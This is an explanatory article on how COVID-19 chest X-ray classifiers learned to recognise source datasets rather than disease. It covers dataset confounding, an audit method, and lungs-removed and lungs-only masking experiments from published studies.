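# Experiments testing whether COVID-19 chest X-ray classifiers recognise the source dataset instead of the disease

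## How COVID-19 X-ray datasets were assembled, and how to audit one

A chest X-ray classifier is a program that takes a chest X-ray and returns a diagnosis. Air-filled lungs look dark on an X-ray, and pneumonia shows up as paler, hazier patches. COVID-19 pneumonia usually produces several patches near the edges of both lungs, though no single X-ray sign is specific to the disease. In early 2020, hospitals were short of laboratory tests for the virus, but X-ray machines were widely available, fast and cheap to use, so many research groups set out to build a classifier that could detect COVID-19 from the image alone.

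Most of these classifiers were convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of small filters and output a score for each possible diagnosis. Training gradually adjusts the filters until the scores match the labels on a set of example images. The network can learn to use any pattern that predicts the label, whether it is in the lungs, the bones or the lettering at the edge of the film. A pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease is called a shortcut.

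Researchers measure what a network has learned by testing it on images that they kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of those images that it classifies correctly. Sensitivity is the same share for COVID-19 images alone, and specificity is the share for all other images. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when one class is rare. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, report that COVID-Net, one of the best-known early systems, used 183 COVID-19 images, 5,538 pneumonia images and 8,066 healthy ones. If the task were only to say whether each of those images showed COVID-19, a program that always answered no would be 98.7% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, would be 50%. Another common measure is the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive image above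 a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

The source of the test images also matters. An internal test uses held-out images from the same sources as the training images, while an external test uses images from other sources. The striking early results came almost entirely from internal tests.

### Fifty adults and fifty children

Narin, Kaya and Pamuk (2020) reported one of the first of those results in *Automatic Detection of Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19) Using X-ray Images*. They took 50 images of COVID-19 patients from one public collection and 50 normal images from another, shrank them all to 224 by 224 pixels, and trained three networks that had already been trained to classify ordinary photographs. They split the 100 images into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated until every part had served as the test. The best network, ResNet50,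 recognised 48 of the 50 COVID-19 images (96% sensitivity) and all 50 normal ones (100% specificity), for an accuracy of 98%. The paper became one of the most influential in the field. Djetoyom, Ngueilbaye and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research in Medical Imaging*, counted 2,393 citations of its later journal version.

The COVID-19 images came from the Cohen repository, which Joseph Cohen and colleagues began assembling in early 2020 from websites and publications, sometimes by extracting pictures from PDF files. The normal images came from the Guangzhou pediatric dataset, which contains more than 5,000 X-rays of children aged one to five from a women's and children's hospital in Guangzhou, China. Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues examined the Cohen repository in August 2020 for *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19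 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (2020) and found that its youngest patient was 20 and the mean age was 54.

Suppose a network learned nothing about COVID-19 and only learned to tell children from adults. A small child's chest has different proportions from an adult's, and the difference survives resizing. If the ages in Narin and colleagues' sample followed the same pattern, a network that labelled every adult "COVID-19" and every child "normal" would have scored 100 out of 100, two better than ResNet50. This does not prove that ResNet50 used age, but we cannot tell from its 98% score whether it had learned to recognise the disease or the patient's age group.

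The two collections differ in more than age. Their images came from different hospitals and machines, and were made public by different routes. All of these differences coincide with the diagnosis, because every positive image comes from one collection and every negative image from the other. An image's source dataset is the collection it originally came from, and a composite dataset is made by merging several source datasets. Confounding by source occurs when the source dataset predicts the diagnosis label, so that a classifier can predict the label by recognising the source.

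Narin and colleagues named the small number of COVID-19 images as the main problem with their study. More images from the same two sources would have left the confounding unchanged. Five-fold testing does not help either, since every fold pairs source and label in the same way.

### Why nearly everyone merged datasets

By August 2020 the Cohen repository held about 650 images, of which about 450 showed COVID-19 and only 20 showed no disease, according to Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues. A group that wanted to train a network on "COVID-19 versus healthy" therefore had little choice but to take images of healthy lungs from another collection, and the large, well-organised collections all dated from before the pandemic.

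*Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias* (Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues, 2021), a systematic review of the datasets, shows how common this became. The reviewers searched Google's dataset search engine and looked for references to datasets in papers on PubMed, medRxiv and arXiv from January 2020 to the end of March 2021. They excluded every dataset that lacked real COVID-19 cases, had too little documentation to judge, only gathered individual case reports, or repackaged other datasets.

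The direct search found 112 datasets, of which three passed screening. The search through papers found 64, of which nine passed, including the same three. Even for these nine, the documentation was incomplete. It covered patients' ages for only six, treatment for two, and possible sources of error for three.

The reviewers also counted what 201 peer-reviewed papers had actually used (a paper could use several kinds of dataset, so the shares overlap):

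| Kind of dataset | Share of the 201 papers |
|---|---|
| Case collections, in which radiologists share individual cases | 70% |
| The Cohen repository, itself a case collection | 68% |
| Datasets from before the pandemic | 60% |
| Datasets repackaged from other datasets | about a third |
| Private hospital datasets | 17% |

Hardly anyone used the nine better-documented datasets. Only one of them, the Spanish set ActualMed, had more than two references, and it was the worst documented of the nine. None of the nine appeared in the papers before November 2020, so groups working in March or April of that year had little choice of dataset.

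Even before anyone merges them, case collections do not represent the patients of any particular hospital. Radiologists publish cases to teach one another, so they choose the instructive ones. A network that does well on such a collection may do worse on routine cases.

### What goes wrong in a composite dataset

Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues use the word "remix" for a merged collection that someone redistributes as a new dataset. The better-known phrase, "Frankenstein datasets", means much the same thing and comes from a different systematic review, which assessed models rather than datasets. The example in that review is a collection whose makers combined several datasets without realising that one of them already contained another. The reviewers searched papers from January to early October 2020, examined 62 whose methods were documented well enough to assess, and judged none of the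 models to be of potential clinical use. Sixteen of the 62 papers had used the Guangzhou children as a comparison group, commonly without mentioning that they were children.

COVIDx, the dataset behind COVID-Net, was probably the combined dataset most widely used to train networks. Its makers changed it several times. Maguolo and Nanni note that the healthy images in the original version were children's X-rays. By August 2020, the COVID-19 images came from the Cohen repository, two smaller collections named Figure1 and ActualMed, and the COVID-19 Radiography Database, a combined dataset on the data-sharing site Kaggle. The pneumonia and normal images came from a 2018 competition run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which had taken them from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) archive.

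In *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021) examined a version of COVIDx after removing images from the larger classes to balance it. Their version had 3,027 COVID-19 images and 4,347 images of other pneumonia, 4,305 of which came from the RSNA competition. If those counts refer to the same set of images, a rule that labelled every RSNA image "pneumonia" and every other image "COVID-19" would misclassify only 42 of the 7,374 images, an accuracy of 99.4%, without using any information about the lungs. The sources also differed in ways that a network could plausibly detect. The RSNA images measured 1,024 pixels on each side and those from the Radiography Database 299, so resizing them to a common format could leave different traces. In the ActualMed images, Harkness and colleagues found disk-shaped markers that appeared consistently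 in the COVID-19 cases.

They also suspected that age was a confounder, because the children's images in COVIDx were almost all in the non-COVID pneumonia class. Judging by their own figures, the problem looks minor in that version, since the children's images came mainly through the Radiography Database and at most 42 of the pneumonia images came from outside the RSNA dataset. Age matters far more when the comparison group is made up entirely of small children, as in Narin and colleagues' dataset.

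Repackaging also damaged the labels. The RSNA competition asked entrants to locate "lung opacities", pale areas that can have many causes, and the makers of COVIDx labelled all of these images as pneumonia. When Harkness and colleagues traced the 4,305 images back to the NIH archive, they found that only 264, about 6%, had originally been labelled "pneumonia". That figure is uncertain because software extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' reports, and many of the labels are wrong. But even with a generous allowance for error, the class mixes pneumonia with fluid around the lungs, emphysema and masses. The normal class left out RSNA images that were abnormal but showed no lung opacities, which made the task easier than it would be in a hospital. Harkness and colleagues retrained three published networks on COVIDx, and these reached 86% to 88% accuracy on its own test images but no more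 than 45% on images from elsewhere. Shortcuts, bad labels and a harder test could all have contributed to that fall, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

Duplicates cause a different kind of error. If the same image appears in both the training set and the test set, the network can classify it correctly by memorising it, and the test no longer measures performance on new patients. This can easily happen by accident when datasets are merged. The Cohen repository had absorbed a German collection of about 240 images from 71 patients in Hannover. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues found that one group had trained its model on the Cohen repository and then validated it on the Hannover images. The test images were therefore already part of the training collection, even though they appeared to be external data from a named hospital in another country.

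Other duplicates are harder to catch. The COVIDx team removed images that shared a web address, but Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues still found two entries, under different patient numbers, for a 28-year-old man with a temperature of 39.1 °C. Both had the same clinical notes, including six days of fever and a friend with similar symptoms. The entries almost certainly describe one man, whose case reached the dataset by two routes.

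### The audit

An audit can find all of these faults without a neural network, using only the list of images and whatever information came with them. It should come before the more elaborate tests. The steps below follow from the advice of Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues to modellers.

**The first step is to trace every image to its primary source**, meaning the hospital or publication where it first appeared, not the website that supplied the download. Dataset names are a poor guide to the source. Narin and colleagues refer to the Guangzhou dataset by its Kaggle title, "Chest X-Ray Images (Pneumonia)", which doesn't indicate that the X-rays are of children, and Maguolo and Nanni call the same dataset KAG. If a dataset is a remix of others, the safest course is to merge the original collections afresh and publish a list of the images chosen from each.

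Tracing has become harder over time. Djetoyom and colleagues identified 172 datasets in 450 studies of COVID-19 X-rays and CT scans from 2020 to 2024. They classed 95 (55%) as recomposed from other datasets and found that 40 (23%) were no longer available. The number unavailable may well be too low, because they excluded papers whose data had disappeared. Only about a fifth of the datasets came from sources they considered reliable. Yet their list of ten recommended datasets includes both COVIDx and the COVID-19 Radiography Database, so a dataset recommended in a recent review still needs to be traced.

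A dataset's download page may also omit known faults. In *In the Picture*, a review of medical imaging datasets, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers often discover shortcuts and labelling errors after a dataset is released, but nobody links these findings to the dataset. Even CheXpert, a large and respected X-ray collection from Stanford, does not link to documentation that some of its creators wrote later. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues propose a public database that would connect each dataset to later findings about it, and have built a demonstration with 16 datasets. For now, an auditor has to search the literature for each source by name.

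**Step 2: tabulate source against label.** For Narin and colleagues' data the table is very small:

| Source dataset | COVID-19 | Normal | Patients' ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen repository | 50 | 0 | adults (20 and over in August 2020) |
| Guangzhou pediatric dataset | 0 | 50 | 1 to 5 |

A single number can summarise such a table. Give every image the commonest label in its source, and count how often that is right:

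$$\text{source-only accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\max_{y}\, n(s,y)$$

$n(s,y)$ is the number of images from source $s$ with label $y$, and $N$ is the total number of images. For the table above, the result is (50 + 50)/100, or 100%. If each source had supplied 25 images with each label, it would be (25 + 25)/100, or 50%, which is chance level. When the classes differ greatly in size, balanced accuracy is a better measure, as COVID-Net's 183 images illustrate. If a classifier's internal accuracy is no higher than the source-only accuracy, recognising the source would be enough to explain it.

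The table does not show whether a network can identify the source from the pixels, but Maguolo and Nanni found that one could, even with most of the lung area blacked out. If the zeros in the table leave every source with only one label, the data never show the disease and its absence under the same conditions, and Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues knew of no method that could correct for this.

**Step 3 is to tabulate age against label.** The same table with age bands instead of sources will reveal a comparison group of children, but ages are often missing. The public files of the Guangzhou dataset contain none, so the auditor has to find the age range in the documentation. A 2024 assessment of 192 health datasets used for AI during the pandemic found that only 43% reported age and only 48% reported country of origin, and that some contained undisclosed old X-rays of children.

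A third table is worth making for the scanning position. Patients who can stand usually face the detector, with the beam entering from behind, while staff X-ray bed-bound patients from the front with a portable machine. Sicker patients therefore tend to be X-rayed from the front. In ActualMed, which comes from a single source, Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues found that COVID-19 was significantly more common among the images taken from the front. A network can therefore use scanning position as a shortcut even when the source table shows no problem.

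**Step 4 is to remove duplicates before dividing the images into training and test sets.** A program can easily find identical files, but finding resized or recompressed copies requires comparing the pictures themselves. Cases like the 28-year-old's may be detectable only through matching ages, temperatures and clinical notes. Different images of the same patient are not duplicates, but they should also be kept in the same set, since a network can learn to recognise a person's ribs or pacemaker. The Hannover collection averages more than three images per patient, so dividing it randomly by image would put many of its patients in both sets.

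## Testing whether the source can be recognised with the lungs blacked out

An audit can show that the source predicts the label, but not that a network can recognise the source from the pixels. One way to find out is the lungs-removed test, in which researchers black out the lungs, then train and test a network on what remains: the shoulders, neck and arms, the top of the abdomen, the empty film around the body and any lettering on it. COVID-19 pneumonia shows up in the lungs, so a network that never sees them should do little better than guess. If it does much better, something else in the images predicts the label.

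### Naming the source from the edge of the image

Maguolo and Nanni ran an early version of the test in 2020. They trained AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, to identify the dataset each image came from instead of the diagnosis. The four datasets were the NIH archive, CheXpert, the Guangzhou pediatric dataset and the Cohen repository, which then held 144 frontal X-rays.

They resized each image so that its shorter side measured 360 pixels, put a black square in the centre, and then shrank the result to the 227 by 227 pixels that AlexNet accepts. They tried squares 300, 270 and 240 pixels wide, which cover 69%, 56% and 44% of a square image. The largest square leaves a strip at least 30 pixels wide on every side, so a little lung could still show in some images.

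The Cohen repository had no separate test set, so Maguolo and Nanni divided it into 11 groups, trained AlexNet on ten and tested it on the eleventh, and repeated this until each group had been the test set once. As far as the records allowed, they put all the images uploaded by one doctor into the same group. Otherwise AlexNet might have recognised a hospital or machine it had seen in training. The other three datasets had their own test images, which all 11 networks classified.

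The table gives the AUC for each pair of sources. For the last column, Maguolo and Nanni also equalised the contrast and cropped the images to similar proportions, because CheXpert images have visibly stronger contrast and the shape of an image can reveal its source.

| Pair of sources | 300-pixel square | 270-pixel square | 240-pixel square, equalised and cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH and CheXpert | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
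| NIH and Guangzhou | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| NIH and Cohen | 0.928 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| CheXpert and Guangzhou | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| CheXpert and Cohen | 0.987 | 0.965 | 0.957 |
| Guangzhou and Cohen | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.974 |
| *Cohen images named correctly* | *88 of 144* | *90 of 144* | *59 of 144* |

Narin and colleagues combined two sources, Guangzhou and Cohen. AlexNet, an older and weaker network than their ResNet50, could tell the two sources apart almost perfectly with most of the lung area hidden. The CheXpert figures are the least reliable, because AlexNet's 363 predictions on CheXpert images work out to only 33 images classified 11 times each.

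With the largest square (the last row of the table), AlexNet named only 61% of the Cohen images correctly and assigned 33 of the 144 to NIH, a weakness that isn't apparent from the AUCs. It rarely mislabelled images in the other direction, with only about 3% of its predictions for images from the other datasets being "Cohen", and the high AUCs depend largely on this. If the task is treated as "Cohen or not", the balanced accuracy is about 79%, which is far above chance but much less impressive than the AUC of 0.993. An AUC depends only on ranking, so a Cohen image that AlexNet labels "NIH" still helps the AUC if its Cohen score is higher than that of most real NIH images. *Inteligencia artificial explicable, una perspectiva al problema de la clasificación automática* (López Cabrera and Pérez Díaz, 2022) cites the experiment as classification with more than 90% accuracy, which confuses AUC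 with accuracy.

All these numbers come from the 2020 preprint. The abstract of Maguolo and Nanni's journal version, published in 2021, is identical.

### Why the result is a minimum

The black square over the lungs also hides information about the source. Maguolo and Nanni therefore describe their results as a minimum for how well a network could recognise the source from the whole image.

In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) later tested how much source information the centre of an image can hold. They also trained networks to identify the source, but they kept the lungs and removed the surroundings. They took 100,000 frontal images from each of four large collections: NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR from the United States, and PadChest from Spain. They saved all the images in one format and size, put all of each patient's images in either the training set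 or the test set, cropped every image tightly around the lungs, and covered the top corners, where machine markings usually appear. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a source's images that the network finds with the share of its guesses for that source that are right. Random guessing among four equally common sources would give about 25%.

| What the network saw | F1 score of ResNet50 |
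|---|---|
| Image cropped around the lungs | 99.3% |
| Lungs, heart and main vessels, all else black | 99.0% |
| Flat map of the organs, without X-ray texture | 86.6% |
| Thin outlines of the organs | 88.6% |
| Cropped image with all its pixels shuffled | 62.5% |

Shuffling the pixels destroys every shape and leaves little more than the mix of greys, yet ResNet50 still identified the right source far more often than chance. The outlines contain no greys, but they show the size and position of the organs. In PadChest, for example, the lungs fill a larger part of the picture than in the American collections. The source signal is therefore not confined to one place that a mask could cover, so a low score on the lungs-removed test would not prove that a dataset is free of it.

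### Leaving one comparison source out

In their second experiment, Maguolo and Nanni trained AlexNet to classify images as "Cohen" or "not Cohen". They took the "not Cohen" training images from two of the other three datasets and the "not Cohen" test images from the third. When they again grouped the Cohen images by uploading doctor, the AUC was 0.68 with NIH as the third dataset, 0.62 with CheXpert and 0.36 with Guangzhou. Grouping by patient changed only the Guangzhou value, to 0.42.

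Maguolo and Nanni blacked out the centre of the images here too, so there was almost no disease to detect and the ideal result was 0.5. A value above or below 0.5 means that AlexNet was still using something other than the lungs. These numbers therefore do not measure how well AlexNet detects COVID-19 in new data.

An AUC of 0.36 means that AlexNet gave a random Guangzhou image a higher "Cohen" score than a random Cohen image 64% of the time. This can happen because the Cohen images, which came from doctors all over the world, have no consistent style, whereas the NIH and CheXpert images each do. AlexNet seems to have learned to recognise those two styles and to label everything else "Cohen". The Guangzhou images differ from both styles even more than the Cohen images do, so they received the highest Cohen scores. Maguolo and Nanni's plot of AlexNet's internal representation of the images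 supports this explanation, because the Cohen images lay closer to each of the other datasets than those datasets lay to one another. They also report that the networks labelled nearly every test image "Cohen". A COVID-19 classifier that had learned the same rule would diagnose COVID-19 in almost everyone at a new hospital.

### Diagnosis without lungs

A fixed square can leave the outer edges of the lungs visible, which is where COVID-19 pneumonia often appears. Those edges could have helped AlexNet with the Cohen images, but they cannot explain how it separated NIH from CheXpert, because neither dataset contains COVID-19 cases. Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues (2021) masked the lungs more exactly in *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*. They trained a segmentation network, which marks every pixel as lung or not lung, and used it to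 remove the lungs from the images in COVIDx. A lung-shaped hole still shows the outline of the lungs, so they made another version with black rectangles over the whole lung area. On each version they trained five networks, including two versions of COVID-Net, from scratch or from general-purpose weights to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal images.

| Network | Whole image | Lungs removed | Lungs boxed out |
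|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-Net CXR3-A | 91.0% | 90.3% | 84.7% |
| COVID-Net CXR4-A | 91.3% | 91.3% | 86.3% |
| AlexNet | 91.7% | 87.3% | 81.7% |
| VGG-11 | 93.0% | 91.0% | 89.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 89.7% |

These are accuracies, and guessing would give 33%. Removing the lungs lowered accuracy by at most 4.4 percentage points, and boxing them out lowered it by 3.6 to 10 points. The two COVID-Net versions detected slightly more of the COVID-19 cases with the lungs boxed out (88% and 92%) than with the whole image (87% and 89%), but the test set had only 100 COVID-19 images, so the differences are one image and three images.

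Such results have at least two possible explanations. The networks may have recognised the source, or X-rays of COVID-19 patients may look different outside the lungs, for instance because these patients are sicker and have more tubes and electrodes on their chests. In *How intra-source imbalanced datasets impact the performance of deep learning for COVID-19*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested these explanations by running the same experiment on two datasets. Qata-COV19 was a composite of 3,761 positive images from five sources and 3,761 negative images from seven others, so no source supplied both classes. In BIMCV, a single image bank in the Valencia region of Spain supplied 2,461 images of each class. The two datasets shared positive images from Valencia but had no negative images in common.

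A VGG-16 network reached an AUC of 0.998 on the composite dataset Qata-COV19, both with whole images and with the lungs boxed out. On BIMCV, where both classes come from one image bank, the AUC was 0.734 with whole images and 0.525 without lungs. If COVID-19 patients' X-rays differed greatly outside the lungs, the network should have been able to use that difference on BIMCV too. It performed close to chance there, although the uncertainty (±0.075) allows for a weak signal. This is the clearest evidence that networks succeed without lungs on composite datasets mainly because the source predicts the label. The drop in whole-image AUC from 0.998 to 0.734 also shows how much the source can inflate a result.

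### When one source supplies both classes

Other single-source datasets did less well on this kind of test. In *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021) studied ordinary pneumonia in PadChest, RSNA and CheXpert, which each contain both pneumonia patients and controls. They traced the lungs with a segmentation network and blacked them out in stages, from a patch inside each lung to the whole lung. At each stage, they trained a VGG16 network to separate pneumonia from controls. If a dataset has no shortcuts, the AUC should fall towards 0.5 as more of the lungs is covered.

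With the lungs completely blacked out, the AUC was still about 0.88 in PadChest, 0.79 in RSNA and 0.74 in CheXpert. (Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues refer to PadChest as BIMCV, but it is not the COVID-19 dataset that Zhang and colleagues used.) The RSNA figure is less reliable because the lungs in those images were harder to trace, so some lung may have remained visible.

They also built a mixed dataset of a kind common in 2020, with 4,878 controls from CheXpert and 424 COVID-19 images from the Cohen repository. Blacking out the lungs made little difference to the result. Starting with the lungs alone and gradually adding the surroundings did not improve it either. A network could apparently separate the classes equally well from either part of the image, which fits Dack and Dai's finding that source information is present throughout.

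Pneumonia blurs the borders of the lungs, so a segmentation network may make different mistakes on sick patients than on healthy ones, and a classifier could then learn the diagnosis from the shape of the mask. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues checked this by repeating the PadChest experiment with rectangles the size of the lungs. They found no significant difference, so the outline of the mask does not explain the 0.88. Its size might still matter in other data. In *Mask of truth* (2024), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues tested the effect of mask size on photographs of the back of the eye. They blacked out the optic disc, where doctors look for glaucoma, and trained networks on what was left. When they then enlarged the black area only in the glaucoma images, the networks' AUC rose. Maguolo and Nanni's identical squares avoid this problem but leave some lung uncovered.

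Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues had kept only images taken with the beam entering from behind, which rules out the most obvious difference in scanning position. In PadChest, VGG16 may still have used differences between the machines that scanned pneumonia patients and controls, or between the equipment on their chests. It may also have used differences in the heart and other anatomy outside the lungs, and some of those differences are real medical information.

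Treatment can leave a particularly strong cue. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) recounts how Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on NIH images to detect a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a drain through the chest wall. Its AUC was 0.940 on images with a drain and 0.770 on those without, though patients without a drain were the ones who most needed a diagnosis. A high score on the lungs-removed test can therefore point to a shortcut even when every image comes from one hospital. The score does not identify the shortcut, and it is not by itself evidence of confounding by source.

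Sourget and colleagues looked for the missing explanation in a larger experiment on PadChest. They used 93,203 images and trained networks to detect five conditions: pneumonia, an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs, and partial loss of air from a lung. With the lungs covered by boxes, the lowest AUC was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple statistical model given only the patient's birth year, sex and scanning position reached 0.60 for the same condition, so the networks were using more than those three facts. A radiology resident with five years of experience also examined a sample of the images. The resident found two of the 35 cases of disease in images with the lungs covered, and one of those was an enlarged heart that was still visible. The networks were therefore mostly using information that this resident could not see or could not interpret as a sign of disease.

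### Information that is available and information that a network uses

Most of these experiments train a new network on masked images. They show that information about the label is available outside the lungs, but not whether a network trained on whole images uses it, since the disease may have been easier for that network to recognise. AlexNet's success in separating the Guangzhou and Cohen images makes it plausible, but does not prove, that Narin and colleagues' ResNet50 did the same.

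To test what a network uses, one has to train it on whole images and then change the images it is given. Sourget and colleagues also did this. For all five conditions, their networks performed better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs. For pneumonia and two of the other conditions, performance on the lungs alone was near or below chance. This suggests that the networks relied heavily on the area around the lungs. But an image with only the lungs is mostly black and unlike the training images, which may partly explain the poor results. Sourget and colleagues measured how similar the networks' internal representations of masked and whole images were, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.90 for images without lungs and 0.76 for images with only the lungs, so the lungs-only images were less familiar to the networks.

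Sourget and colleagues also tested networks on 22,004 images from the NIH archive. Those trained on PadChest images with the lungs blacked out scored between 0.51 and 0.63, which would be consistent with relying on cues that exist only in PadChest. However, this result is similarly hard to interpret because the NIH images were whole, so both the source and the masking had changed.

Some researchers have instead compared networks trained on whole images with networks trained only on the lung area. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports slightly worse results with cropped images at a British hospital centre, and suggests cropping removed shortcuts such as annotations. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025), a ResNet50 trained on NIH images to detect various abnormalities also did best without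 masking. We would expect both results if networks use the area around the lungs, but cropping can also remove useful anatomy.

Many papers use heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer, to try to determine whether the network recognises the disease or the dataset. Sadre and colleagues found that their heatmaps usually highlighted the lungs when these were visible. When they removed the lungs and retrained the network, the highlights moved to places such as the stomach and arms, and the accuracy hardly changed. Highlighted lungs do not show that a network used signs of disease, because Dack and Dai's heatmaps also concentrated on the lungs even though their networks had learned only to identify the dataset.

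Zhang and colleagues obtained more direct evidence that a network uses the source to classify images. In Qata-COV19, every image from the Valencia image bank was positive. They showed positive and negative images from Valencia to a network trained on whole Qata-COV19 images, and it classified all of them as COVID-19.

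## Testing with only the lungs visible, and with changed sources

In the lungs-only test, the reverse of the lungs-removed test, researchers black out everything except the lungs. A network that still does well may have recognised COVID-19 pneumonia, but it may also have found traces of the source within the lungs. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change where the images come from.

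### One hospital and its borrowed negatives

Tartaglione, Barbano and colleagues (2020), in *Unveiling COVID-19 from CHEST X-Ray with Deep Learning*, combined both steps. They used CORDA, a dataset in which one hospital supplied both classes, which was rare at the time. It contains 447 X-rays of 386 patients who had a fever or respiratory symptoms and took a swab test at a hospital in Turin between 16 and 30 March 2020. Of these X-rays, 297 came from patients who tested positive and 150 from patients who tested negative. The two groups had similar complaints and went to the same radiology unit.

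Because CORDA had too few negatives, Tartaglione and colleagues added some from the Guangzhou pediatric dataset. One of their training sets had 207 positives and 105 negatives from CORDA and 102 negatives from Guangzhou. They equalised the contrast of every image, used a segmentation network to remove everything but the lungs, and blurred the edge of the mask. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet50, first to recognise pneumonia in the Guangzhou images and then to recognise COVID-19 in the processed images.

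| Training images | Test images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORDA | CORDA | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| CORDA and Guangzhou | CORDA and Guangzhou | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| CORDA and Guangzhou | CORDA | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

Adding the Guangzhou children raised the balanced accuracy from 0.56 to 0.91, but ResNet-18 became no better at distinguishing infected from uninfected patients in Turin. It now labelled most of the Turin patients "COVID-19", whether or not they had it. A ResNet-18 without the earlier training on Guangzhou images had almost the same results (0.91 on the mixed test and 0.53 on CORDA), so that training was not responsible. The best ResNet-18 trained and tested on CORDA alone reached 0.67.

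The specificity of 0.94 does not fit the published description of the test set, which lists 45 negatives from CORDA and 45 from Guangzhou. A specificity of 0.24 on CORDA means ResNet-18 classified 11 of those 45 negatives correctly. Even if it classified all the Guangzhou negatives correctly, its specificity on the mixed test would be (11 + 45)/90, or 0.62.

The fuller tables in Tartaglione and colleagues' preprint point to an explanation. They include the diagnostic odds ratio, which compares the odds of a positive result in patients with and without the disease. For the mixed test it is 122.67. ResNet-18 found 79 of the 90 positives and missed 11, and the published ratio then follows if there were 37 false alarms among 669 negatives:

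$$\frac{79/11}{37/632} \approx 122.67$$

The same count fits the published accuracy and F1 score, and two other ResNet-18 results on this test also imply 669 negatives. Subtracting CORDA's 45 Turin patients leaves 624, the number of images in the test folder of the public Guangzhou dataset. Tartaglione and colleagues therefore seem to have tested on the whole folder instead of 45 images from it. If so, ResNet-18 wrongly classified 34 of the 45 Turin patients as having COVID-19 but only 3 of the 624 Guangzhou images, which show children and made up 93% of the negatives. With 45 Guangzhou images, as the paper describes, its balanced accuracy would have been about 0.75.

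Tartaglione and colleagues also plotted ResNet-18's internal representation of the images, using a method that places similar images close together. The CORDA images lay apart from the Guangzhou images whatever their COVID-19 label. If ResNet-18 had separated the images by disease, CORDA's negatives should have lain with the Guangzhou images, which were all negative. In a plot of CORDA and RSNA images, which also predate COVID-19, the two sources did not form clear groups. ResNet-18 had apparently learned what the Guangzhou images had in common and treated everything else alike. Consistent with this, its balanced accuracy was again 0.56 when RSNA images replaced the Guangzhou images in the test set. At the same sensitivity, this means that it labelled about three-quarters of the negatives "COVID-19".

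This experiment does not show which features of the lung region still indicated the source dataset. The Guangzhou patients were small children, so the size and shape of their lungs may have been enough to identify it.

### Source traces within the lungs

A more direct approach is to train a network to identify the source from the lungs alone. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021) did this in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, using 2,678 images from the Cohen repository, RSNA and a group of smaller sources. The F1 score was 0.93 with whole images and 0.78 with only the lungs, so removing the surroundings removed some of the source information but left much of it. RSNA images remained especially easy to recognise, with an F1 score of 0.91. However, most of the COVID-19 images came from the Cohen repository and most of the normal ones from RSNA, so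 signs of disease could have helped the networks identify the source. Dack and Dai's experiment had no COVID-19 class, and their networks still identified the source almost perfectly from the lungs, heart and main vessels.

Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, tested how much performance a COVID-19 classifier loses when only the lungs are visible. They examined five networks: VGG19, ResNet50, InceptionV3, DenseNet201 and COVID-Net. They had only a version of COVID-Net already trained by its makers, so they used the other four networks for experiments that required retraining. They resized all images to 512 by 512 pixels and equalised the contrast. Each test set had 300 COVID-19 images and 300 negatives.

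The table compares networks trained and tested on COVIDx, in which the RSNA competition supplied all the negatives and five other collections supplied the positives. Precision is the share of the images a network labels "COVID-19" that are COVID-19 images.

| Network | Whole images: precision / sensitivity | Lungs only: precision / sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.98 / 0.85 | 0.97 / 0.80 |
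| ResNet50 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.97 / 0.87 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.98 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.80 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.95 / 0.86 |

When Dhont and colleagues tested the lungs-only networks on images from BIMCV, the image bank in the Valencia region, precision fell to between 0.61 and 0.63 and sensitivity to between 0.43 and 0.71. This drop suggests that the networks had not simply been recognising pneumonia in the lungs. Dhont and colleagues conclude that the networks were recognising the source from overall differences in contrast or noise, not from lettering. The experiment shows that a network can manage without lettering outside the lungs, but it does not single out contrast or noise, because a lungs-only image also preserves the size, shape and position of the lungs.

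*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks called "shortcut detectives" to test whether a single property, such as sharpness or contrast, can separate the two classes of a dataset. Sharpness and contrast each separated the classes in COVIDx, but neither did in BIMCV or in two other datasets that medical professionals had assembled.

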